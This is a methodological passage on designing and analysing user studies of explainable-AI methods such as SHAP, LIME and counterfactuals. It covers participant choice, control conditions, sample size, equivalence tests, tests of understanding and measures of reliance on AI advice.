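The rule contained nothing new for one specialist, but another cardiologist in the same interviews thought such a rule would be useful in an unfamiliar specialty. Lay volunteers might therefore have ranked Anchors higher, and their ranking would not have shown what cardiologists want. Participants have to be the intended readers whenever a judgement depends on what the reader already knows, such as whether an explanation is plausible or suggests a sensible action.

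Lay people are a reasonable choice for testing whether a display is legible. For example, a researcher can discover that readers mistake three alternatives for a time series without recruiting cardiologists. Lay people can be a better choice than specialists for forward simulation, because a specialist may predict the model's output from medical knowledge and ignore the explanation.

Recruiting professionals is also expensive. Brown and colleagues paid clinicians $50 for a survey that took 48 minutes on average and still received only 39 complete responses, which they describe as one of the largest samples of clinicians in this kind of research. It makes sense to test a display with lay people first, so that obvious faults such as unclear labels are fixed before the few available professionals see it.

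Recruiting professionals is not enough to make a study application-grounded. Haas and colleagues had planned an application-grounded evaluation but avoid the term for their interviews with cardiologists, because the system was still a prototype and the cardiologists were not using it for their real work.

"Clinicians" may also be too broad a group. In the hospital study, physicians rated the importance of explanations at 1.50 before the survey and 1.89 after it, a significant rise, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often and so have less use for a model's reasons. That is plausible, but they tested the change in each group separately, and they would need to test the difference between the two changes to show that the groups responded differently.

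### Personal traits and the choice between charts and text

Readers with the same job may still differ in personality or experience with charts. *Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such traits affect how people respond to visual and textual explanations. The system in the study recommends videos and articles on concepts that a student has marked as not understood. Each of 54 participants saw the reasons for the recommendations both as visuals, such as coloured bands and bar charts, and as template text with the same information.

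Participants rated the visuals higher than the text for trust (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and satisfaction (4.21 against 4.01 on a five-point scale). Ratings of control and transparency did not differ significantly. When asked directly, 46 people preferred the visuals, six preferred the text, and two wanted both.

A few traits seemed to change the size of the advantage:

| Trait | Effect on the advantage of visuals |
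|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Visuals increased the sense of control only for highly agreeable people |
| Conscientiousness | Visuals increased trust and satisfaction for people with average or high scores, but not low ones |
| Intuitive decision-making | Visuals increased trust by 0.42 points for people with low scores, and by only 0.07 (not significant) for those with high scores |
| Enjoyment of thinking, familiarity with charts, technical expertise | No significant effect |

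These effects are weak evidence. Ul Ain and colleagues examined ten traits and four outcomes, and four of the 40 possible effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The four were also close to the threshold, and none would remain significant after a correction for all 40. The sample size was chosen to detect a medium-sized difference between the formats, but detecting whether that difference varies with a trait takes many more people. They conclude that designers may not need to match the format to a reader's personality, which seems right for now.

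The formats weren't perfectly matched, because the coloured bands were visible immediately while readers of the text had to press a button to see the same similarity scores. Some participants said they preferred the visuals partly because they didn't have to click. The study also measured only opinions, and Ul Ain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text.

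Researchers who assign people to groups at random don't have to measure such traits. If they want to study a particular trait, they should name it in advance and recruit enough people to detect an interaction between the trait and the explanation representation.

### Can a language model replace the raters?

A language model can cheaply rate thousands of explanations in a day. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from SHAP, LIME, DiCE and two methods that describe a model as a whole. GPT-5.4 played the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness.

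To check the ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online. They compared the average human and GPT-5.4 scores for four text explanations on all eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs, and found a correlation of 0.69.

That figure overstates the agreement between people and the language model. If both give every explanation about 6 for clarity and about 3 for actionability, their scores will correlate strongly across the 32 pairs, even if they completely disagree about which explanation is clearer. A researcher choosing between SHAP and DiCE needs agreement within each quality. Here the correlations within each quality ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, where people ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to the model. The correlation for clarity was 0.39. With only four explanations per quality, all from one customer's case, even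 the perfect correlations may be due to chance.

The faithfulness ratings are also questionable because GPT-5.4 was given the explanation and some background but couldn't run the model being explained. Its scores had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the top-ranked features. The prompt named the explainer, so the high scores for SHAP may partly reflect SHAP's reputation.

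GPT-5.4 rated explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity when role-playing an end user than when role-playing a developer, but the researchers didn't compare these ratings with those of actual end users or developers. Ratings also depended on the language model. On simplicity, GPT-5.4's ratings agreed well with Claude Opus 4.7's (0.80) but hardly at all with Mistral Small 4's (0.09).

Newer language models may come closer to human ratings, but researchers would need human ratings to check this. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for screening large numbers of explanations and don't present it as a replacement for people. Before a pilot, it could help find confusing captions or reduce 20 designs to four, but it can't show how often cardiologists would mistake a counterfactual for a time series.

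### What each control isolates

A control condition shows what would have happened without the thing being tested. Researchers testing explanations can choose from several controls, each suited to a different question.

| Control | What participants see | What it means if the real explanation does better |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The prediction | Adding an explanation helped, for whatever reason |
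| Placebic explanation | The prediction and an empty reason | The information in the explanation helped |
| Explanation of another case | The prediction and a real explanation that doesn't belong to it | The fit between explanation and case helped |
| Confidence score only | The prediction and its probability | The explanation added something to the probability, provided that both groups saw it |

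The placebic control comes from a 1970s psychology experiment at a library copier, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked 120 people for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when told "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason.

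Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, ten per group, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who dislikes salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as a request for the user's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third group saw real explanations of how the app used these details.

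| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Of these, agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations apparently raised trust and even changed what people chose. If the researchers had compared only real explanations with no explanations, they would have credited the whole effect to the information. But the information may have mattered too, since the groups were tiny and strong agreement was twice as common with the real explanations. The placebic explanations also weren't completely empty, because they promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation.

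*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) built on this study and added a test of performance. About 100 online workers practised chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. The assistant gave no explanation, a placebic one ("This move is the most advantageous") or an actionable one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Participants then solved new puzzles alone, and earned higher scores for using fewer moves and less time.

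| Average puzzle score | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the assistant | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without it | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, but their ratings of satisfaction and explanation quality did not differ significantly, so a survey alone would have missed the difference. Placebic explanations were no more satisfying than none, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be, based on work by Eiband and colleagues. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

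The chess scores also show why a placebic group shouldn't be the only control. The actionable group scored 0.027 higher than the placebic group but only 0.019 higher than the group without explanations, and the smaller difference was not significant. Part of the larger difference may be due to harm from the placebic explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which people who trained with uninformative heatmaps became worse at predicting an image classifier than people who trained without heatmaps. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A control explanation should therefore be uninformative but not strange, and a group without explanations is needed to check that it is harmless.

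The effect of placebic explanations, which give only empty reasons, also seems to depend on the setting. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up to the chess study, such explanations made decisions to remove online posts seem less biased when the moderator was human, but not when it was an AI.

A generated narrative written for a different case makes a convincing control because it matches the real narrative in length and style. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a study that used this control, in which participants judged the size of a model's error. Every condition included the features and SHAP values. Accuracy was 45.0% without a narrative, 47.9% with the matching narrative and 45.8% with one from a different case. Average confidence was slightly higher with either the matching narrative (3.95) or the mismatched one (3.90) than with none (3.81), though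 only the increase with the matching narrative was clearly significant.

A control condition that shows only the AI's confidence is easy to forget. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones, but did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. The eye-tracking loan study could have used a confidence-only group to test how much of SHAP's appeal came from the probability in its display, which the other displays lacked.

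### How many people

The number of people a study needs depends on the smallest difference it should be able to detect. Researchers usually express this as d, the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores on a 12-question test have a standard deviation of 2, then a difference of one question is d = 0.5. For two separate groups, the approximate number of people per group is

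n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. For half a standard deviation,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 per group

Halving the difference to be detected multiplies this by four, to about 250.

A study of four explainers has six pairs to compare. If all four were equally good and the researcher tested each pair at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 20%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, which raises z₁ to 2.64:

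n = 2 × (2.64 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 97 per group

That makes 388 people in total, compared with 252 without the correction. The second round of the loan study had 57 to 60 people per explainer, so it could easily have missed differences of this size. A researcher who only compares each of three explainers with one control makes three comparisons and needs about 84 people per group.

These numbers refer to complete responses. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the hospital study, where 39 of 62 finished, a researcher would have to recruit about 155 people per group to get 97 complete responses.

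Few researchers can recruit hundreds of professionals. If Brown and colleagues had split their 39 clinicians into three groups of 13, they would have had 80% power only for differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. They instead showed everyone all three types of explanation, so differences between generous and strict raters did not affect the comparison. If people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 32 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation when everyone sees both conditions, compared with 126 in total when they use two separate groups. The drawback is carry-over, where seeing one explanation affects how people respond to the next.

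### No significant difference is not equality

Shymanski and colleagues predicted that placebic and actionable explanations would be equally satisfying, found no significant difference, and counted the prediction as supported. But only 32 and 35 people in these two groups answered the survey, so even if their average ratings had been identical, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended almost half a standard deviation in each direction. The result is compatible with both equal satisfaction and a difference that a designer would care about.

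The same applies to the narratives in *Quality Without Usefulness*. The right narrative multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.24, with an interval from 0.68 to 2.28. If accuracy starts at 45%, that interval corresponds to accuracies of roughly 36% to 65%, so the narrative could have been harmful, useless or very helpful.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that two explanations are about equally good. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true difference lies within it. In practice this means checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one at each end, each at 5%.)

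Suppose two groups of 63 people take the 12-question test, with a standard deviation of 2 and a margin of one question. The 90% interval extends 0.59 questions on either side of the observed difference, and the usual 95% interval extends 0.70.

| Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 to 1.0 | −0.29 to 0.89 | Equivalent within one question |
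| 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.3 | 0.01 to 1.19 | Undecided |
| 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.61 to 1.79 | Different |

A conventional test would give "no significant difference" for both 0.3 and 0.6, although only 0.3 supports equivalence. Researchers have to fix the margin before collecting data, because almost any two explanations are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. For 80% power to show equivalence when there is no true difference, this example needs about 69 people per group, slightly more than the 63 needed to detect a difference as large as the margin.

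### Cases are a sample too

Hospital staff who read about the five patients want to know what would happen with their own. The five are a sample of possible patients, just as the 39 clinicians are a sample of possible readers, and five patients is a very small sample.

In the hospital study, clinicians' ratings of how well they understood the model were 0.20 points lower for the third patient than for the first, a difference as large as that between attributions and the other explanation types. This alone doesn't distort the comparison, because every clinician saw all three types for every patient. It would be a problem if the advantage of attributions also varied between patients. For example, the advantage might be large for a patient with one alarming measurement and absent for a patient with many slightly abnormal ones. Brown and colleagues allowed for some clinicians giving higher ratings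 overall than others, but assumed that each patient raised or lowered all ratings equally.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the advantage of attributions varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ignoring the random variation in single ratings, the standard error of the average advantage is

√(0.5² / number of clinicians + 0.3² / number of patients)

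| Clinicians | Patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 390 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 39 | 20 | 0.10 |

Using four times as many patients would cut the standard error by a third, while even ten times as many clinicians would barely reduce it. Ignoring the variation between patients would give a standard error of 0.08 for the original design, half the correct value. An advantage of 0.2 points would then look convincing, although it could easily be due to the choice of those five patients. The statistical model should therefore treat both participants and cases as random samples, and let the difference between explanations vary across both.

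Treating repeated answers from one person as independent causes a similar error. The chess study's test scores came from 208 puzzle attempts by 70 people, and the analysis appears to count each attempt separately. If attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 208 attempts contain about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the published p-values are too small.

A study can include more cases without lengthening its sessions. A researcher could prepare 40 patients and give each clinician a different random set of five, so that about five clinicians see each patient. Drawing the 40 at random from everyone the model flags would also include false alarms at their natural rate. If there are too few false alarms to analyse, the researcher can add more and give each one less weight when averaging over all patients. The loan study, in which Anchors lost its lead after the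 cases changed, could likewise have asked each participant to make predictions about a different random set of applications.

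## Measuring what readers understood

"Did you understand it?" is a poor question to ask participants, partly because "it" could mean the display, the explanation or the model.

### The display, the explanation and the model

Suppose a loan officer sees a SHAP chart for the applicant from the earlier example, who has a steady income and a good credit history. The chart starts at 0.20, the score of someone with neither. It adds 0.45 for income and 0.25 for credit history, and ends at her score of 0.90. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.45 or more.

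| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Which bar is longer? | Income |
| Explanation | What does the 0.45 next to income mean? | Income's share of the gap between her score and that of someone with neither feature |
| Model | Would the model approve someone with a good credit history but no steady income? | No, the score would be 0.30 |

Anyone who can read a bar chart will answer the display question correctly. An officer who reads every number correctly might still make the subtraction mistake described earlier (0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45) and wrongly answer "yes, just" to the model question.

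Even an officer who knows what the 0.45 means could fail the model question. A model with no interaction, score = 0.2 + 0.45I + 0.25H, would produce the same chart for this applicant but would approve someone with only a good credit history. The chart can't show which of the two models the bank uses, so a wrong answer to a model question may mean that the explanation contains too little information, not that the reader was careless.

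Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 25 tested people's understanding of the model, 22 measured how well people felt they understood it, and only eight tested understanding of the explanation itself. Some papers did more than one of these. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. A study that tests only understanding of the model can't show where readers went wrong. In the QCancer study, most people could find the most important feature but didn't know what its percentage meant, so clearer bars would not have helped them.

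### Versions of forward simulation

Besides forward simulation, Rong and colleagues list several related tasks, which would look like this in the loan example:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative simulation | Which of these applicants gets the highest score? |
| Counterfactual simulation | What change would turn this approval into a refusal? |
| Feature importance query | Which features does the model use? |
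| Marginal effects query | Would a steady income raise this applicant's score? |
| Failure prediction | What does the model decide about an applicant it gets wrong? |

Researchers also use "counterfactual simulation" for a different task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it means seeing a case with its output and explanation, then predicting the output for an altered version of the case. Scores on this task aren't comparable with scores on finding a change that reverses the decision, because someone guessing between two outputs will be right about half the time, while there are many more ways to get the change wrong.

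A forward-simulation test can show or hide the explanation of the test case. Showing it may give away the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. This design also tests memory, and some of their participants found it hard to remember what they had learned.

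How much memory matters depends on the type of explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a small decision tree, a list of feature weights, or a mixture of both. These explanations described the whole model, unlike those from LIME or Anchors. Each person predicted the model's output 40 times, with the explanation sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% in a task about mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% in one about wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

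Which explanation worked better depended on the test. Scores were higher with the tree than with the weights for mushrooms with the explanation visible (78.7% to 65.6%), but lower for wine with the explanation hidden (63.9% to 72.3%). A researcher testing a chart for loan officers should leave it visible if the officers will have it at work, and hide it if the aim is to teach them how the model behaves.

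Researchers also choose whether and when to give feedback. Bin Rawshan and colleagues told participants the model's answer after every forward prediction, so people could learn from the cases as well as from the explanation. No participant worked entirely without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of the 63.9% came from remembering the tree. Baer and colleagues gave feedback only during training, which at least stopped participants from learning during the test.

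Screening also affects the result. Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied 340 participants after screening out another 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations. The scores therefore describe people who could already read the displays, and a bank's customers might do considerably worse.

### What a reader could score without understanding the model

In a test with 14 approvals and 6 refusals, a participant who always answers "approve" scores 70%. Balancing the model's outputs lowers that score to 50%, but participants can still ignore the model and judge the applicants themselves.

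Suppose the model is right about a share *a* of the test cases, and a reader who ignores the explanations is right about a share *r*. With two possible answers and unrelated mistakes, the reader's answers match the model's in

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

of the cases. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong.

| Reader's own accuracy | Score if the model is right on 90% of cases | Score if the model is right on 50% of cases |
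|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An experienced loan officer could score 90% on a test of an accurate model without looking at any explanations. If people and the model tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, the 80% reader's scores in the middle column will be even higher.

Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs from each class. But participants then see a model that is wrong half the time, which may be far from its normal performance. A researcher can instead keep the natural mix and report separate scores for the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The officer with 80% accuracy would match the model on 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second. Someone who understands the model should do well on both, though the test needs enough model errors to measure this.

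A baseline without explanations is necessary because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Hase and Bansal showed 32 students 16 examples without explanations and had them predict the model's outputs for new cases. The students then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. They also predicted outputs for altered cases, with and without explanations. Some students took part twice, giving 39 tests of five explanation methods on two datasets.

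Across both tasks, LIME raised accuracy on income data by 11.3 points from an average of 71%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20 points. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, but its interval included zero. LIME's gain was the only significant result among the ten combinations of method and dataset (p = 0.014), and it would not remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. Practice may also have contributed, because no group repeated the test without explanations. The practice effect was probably small, however, since a combination of four explanation methods raised accuracy on the same data by only 0.3 points.

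### Predicting a model's mistakes

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested whether SHAP and LIME help people predict a model's output when the model is wrong. The model sorted Boston apartments into low, medium and high prices with 93% accuracy. In a trial run, people had reasoned from feature names such as "crime rate" instead of using the explanations, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. The new names made general knowledge much less useful, although people could still work out from the examples which values went with high prices.

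The 46 participants had technical backgrounds, and each saw only LIME (24 people) or SHAP (22). They first answered questions about how features affected the model's decisions on two apartments that it had classified correctly. LIME and SHAP readers had similar overall scores, but SHAP readers' average fell from 8.18 for the apartment with a confident prediction to 5.55 for the one near the decision boundary. When the researchers asked 20 people which apartment had been harder, 15 chose the one with the confident prediction. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the other apartment correctly.

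Participants then studied explanations for three apartments, one from each predicted price class, and predicted the model's output for two more. The model was wrong about both. Afterwards they saw explanations for misclassified apartments and for others near the boundary, and answered the same questions again.

| Correct predictions of the model's output | Before the extra explanations | After them |
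|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| SHAP | 15 of 44 (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time, so people had learned little from the original explanations about what the model would do. Many SHAP readers solved the task themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. Of the 22, 15 identified the true price class, but they often failed to predict the class the model chose.

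The study's "predictability" score partly hides this difference, because the question about the model's output gives one point for getting only the true class right and also one point for getting only the model's output right. The counts in the table are a better measure, and they did not differ significantly between LIME and SHAP either before or after the extra explanations.

Jalali and colleagues recommend showing people misclassified cases. This seems sensible but needs a better test, because the two apartments were the same both times and no group repeated the questions without the extra material. Seeing mistakes may also have made people suspect a mistake. For both apartments, the model had chosen the class just below the correct one, so a reader who guessed "one class too low" would have been right twice.

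Some participants thought features with tiny contributions were important because the SHAP plots changed scale from case to case, which could give those features long bars. A display question about the size of a contribution would have revealed this misreading before the researchers asked anything about the model.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Researchers can also test whether people know what an explanation doesn't show. In the loan example, they could ask whether the chart shows that someone with only a good credit history would be refused. The correct answer is no, even though the system would refuse that person.

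In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) based a study of 200 people in the UK on this idea. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used a health app that predicts disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be correct and any mistakes would come from the reader.

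Each person saw four explanations in random order, with a different disease and patient each time:

- **Feature importance**, a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall
- **Decision surface**, a plot of how one patient's prediction changes with two features while the others stay fixed
- **Counterfactual**, a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
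- **Model architecture**, the whole tree, or the regression's equation and a table of its weights

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of them was true. For example, the importance chart shows that the model relies on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk. Participants also gave their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and rated whether the explanation was easy to understand and detailed enough.

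| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate values are calculated from the published 39% and regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33% on either kind of statement. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. The figures in the table imply that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

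Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they are most likely to over-interpret. The two graphical displays fit this pattern, and people also rated them the easiest to understand. But the model architecture was the hardest to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising what it left open than they were with the graphical displays. Only the counterfactual scored significantly better than the displays on this measure. The pattern comes from only four explanation types, so it is worth testing again before generalising from it. It also doesn't hold for individuals, since people who understood more of what the explanations stated were no worse at recognising what the explanations left open.

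The statements may not have been equally difficult either. People could read the answer about the decision surface from the plot, but for the counterfactual they had to reason from the fact that it gave the *smallest* change. The comparison is fairer for statements about information that the decision surface and the counterfactual didn't provide. In the decision-tree group, both explanations came with the same statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this patient. But one explanation was a picture and the other a sentence, so the study can't separate the effects of content and representation.

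People who were right about what the explanations stated were more confident than people who were wrong. The reverse was true for what the explanations left open, and the difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. Asking people how sure they were would therefore not have revealed these misreadings, and would sometimes have been misleading.

### Pairing explanations to prevent misreadings

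One remedy is a warning, such as "this chart does not show what would happen if a feature changed". But no warning can list everything an explanation doesn't show. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation that supplies the information readers are most likely to infer wrongly from the first.

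They give four criteria for a good partner. It should add something new, may give a broader or more detailed view, should repeat little, and should share enough context for readers to connect the two. The proposal expresses the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the information the two share. The highest possible gain isn't the goal, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine.

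In their example, an attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, so the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that the model's prediction would change if the patient lowered their blood pressure and exercised more. On its own, the counterfactual might lead the patient to think that these two features matter most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol does.

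The same pair would help with the loan chart. Adding "without a steady income, the model would refuse her" would let readers answer the question about the model that they couldn't answer from the SHAP values. The formula is less helpful because the paper suggests components of H, such as length and number of features, but doesn't say how to combine them into a number. The advice has also changed since the 2024 study, which used global importance charts and suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals. The later paper gives counterfactuals with global feature importance as an example of a pair that doesn't fit together.

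Nobody has yet tested these pairs on users. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason for caution, because their combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve users' predictions. A well-chosen pair may do better than four explanations at once. Researchers could compare one explanation, the same explanation with a warning, and the pair, testing readers' understanding with statements about what each explanation leaves open. Xuan and colleagues plan to compare the pairs against warnings.

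### What satisfaction scales measure

Many studies use a questionnaire instead of a test. The best-known is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and in a journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Satisfaction here means the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. The scale has eight statements, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces with five levels of agreement. They cover whether users understand how the model works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and whether it shows them how to use the model, how accurate the model is and when to trust it.

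Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in three ways:

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers judged nine draft statements | They found most relevant; the researchers dropped a confusing one about irrelevant details | The statements look suitable to specialists |
| Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others | 0.86 | The statements measure something in common |
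| Eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as cruise control | Averages of 42.75 and 30.00, p < 0.08 | The scale may detect very bad explanations |

The last check is the most relevant to a user study but also the weakest. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and false statements, so they differed from the good ones much more than a SHAP chart differs from a LIME chart. The average of 42.75 is also above 40, the maximum for eight five-point statements, so the volunteers apparently used a different version of the scale. None of the checks compared satisfaction with scores on a test of understanding.

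Another questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, has ten statements about how effective, efficient and satisfying the process of explaining is. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), this questionnaire's validation consists of one small pilot study in medicine.

In Hoffman and colleagues' framework, a satisfying explanation should help people form an accurate picture of the system, but they recommend measuring that picture separately from satisfaction. In Hase and Bansal's study, people who rated an explanation higher were not measurably better at predicting the model's output for an altered case. For the income data, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Delaunay also found no link between how well people felt they understood and how they scored. VanNostrand and colleagues did find a link, using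 questions that closely matched their explanations.

*Beyond Satisfaction* shows what a researcher could miss by using ratings alone. In the experiment, 189 people learned to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also saw an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. A third group saw the answer with a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

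| | No explanation | Placebic | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test error, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those with placebic ones (p = 0.0025). But the two groups' satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the equivalence test was only just significant (p = 0.048). The study showed neither a difference nor equivalence in ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

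Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and to think the explanations had helped more (r = −0.32). But they had seen their errors and bonus payments during the test, before they filled in the questionnaire, so they may have been rating their own results. To find out whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers should collect the ratings before giving any feedback on the test.

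## Measuring decisions, reliance and trust

A loan officer may understand an explanation and still follow the system's incorrect recommendation. Tests of understanding can't detect this, so researchers also measure people's decisions.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The most informative procedure has three steps. The officer reads the application and records a first answer, sees the system's advice with an explanation, and then gives a final answer. These records provide several measures:

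- **Accuracy of the final decision** is the share of final answers that are right.
- **Switching to right advice** is how often the officer adopts the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice is right.
- **Switching to wrong advice** is how often she adopts it when her first answer was right and the advice is wrong.
- **Weight of advice** is how far a numerical answer moves towards the advice:

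weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, the system says 20%, and she settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If her first answer equals the advice, the measure is undefined.

Counting only reversed decisions can miss smaller effects. Rago and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, describe an earlier study in which family doctors saw QCancer's risk estimates. The doctors' inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

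Asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice may also change their final answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. Results from this procedure may therefore not apply to offices where the advice is visible from the start. Many studies don't collect a first answer, so they can compare only how often people agree with right and wrong advice.

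### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

Suppose loan officers make 100 decisions, and the system's advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The officers' first answers are right in 50 of the 80 cases and 12 of the 20, so they initially disagree with right advice 30 times and with wrong advice 12 times. The table shows invented results for three groups, assuming that nobody changes an answer that matches the advice.

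| | No explanation | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice, out of 30 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Final agreement with right advice, out of 80 | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| Final agreement with wrong advice, out of 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the advice | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 78 | 70 |

The chart and the text both raise agreement with the advice from 70 to 78, but only the chart raises accuracy. With the text, officers accept four more correct pieces of advice and four more incorrect ones, so their accuracy doesn't change.

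How harmful the text looks depends on how much of the advice is wrong. The text raises agreement with right advice from 75% to 80% and agreement with wrong advice from 50% to 70%. With 80 right and 20 wrong pieces of advice, the number of correct decisions doesn't change (80 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.20 = 0). With 50 of each, it falls by 7.5 (50 × 0.05 − 50 × 0.20 = −7.5).

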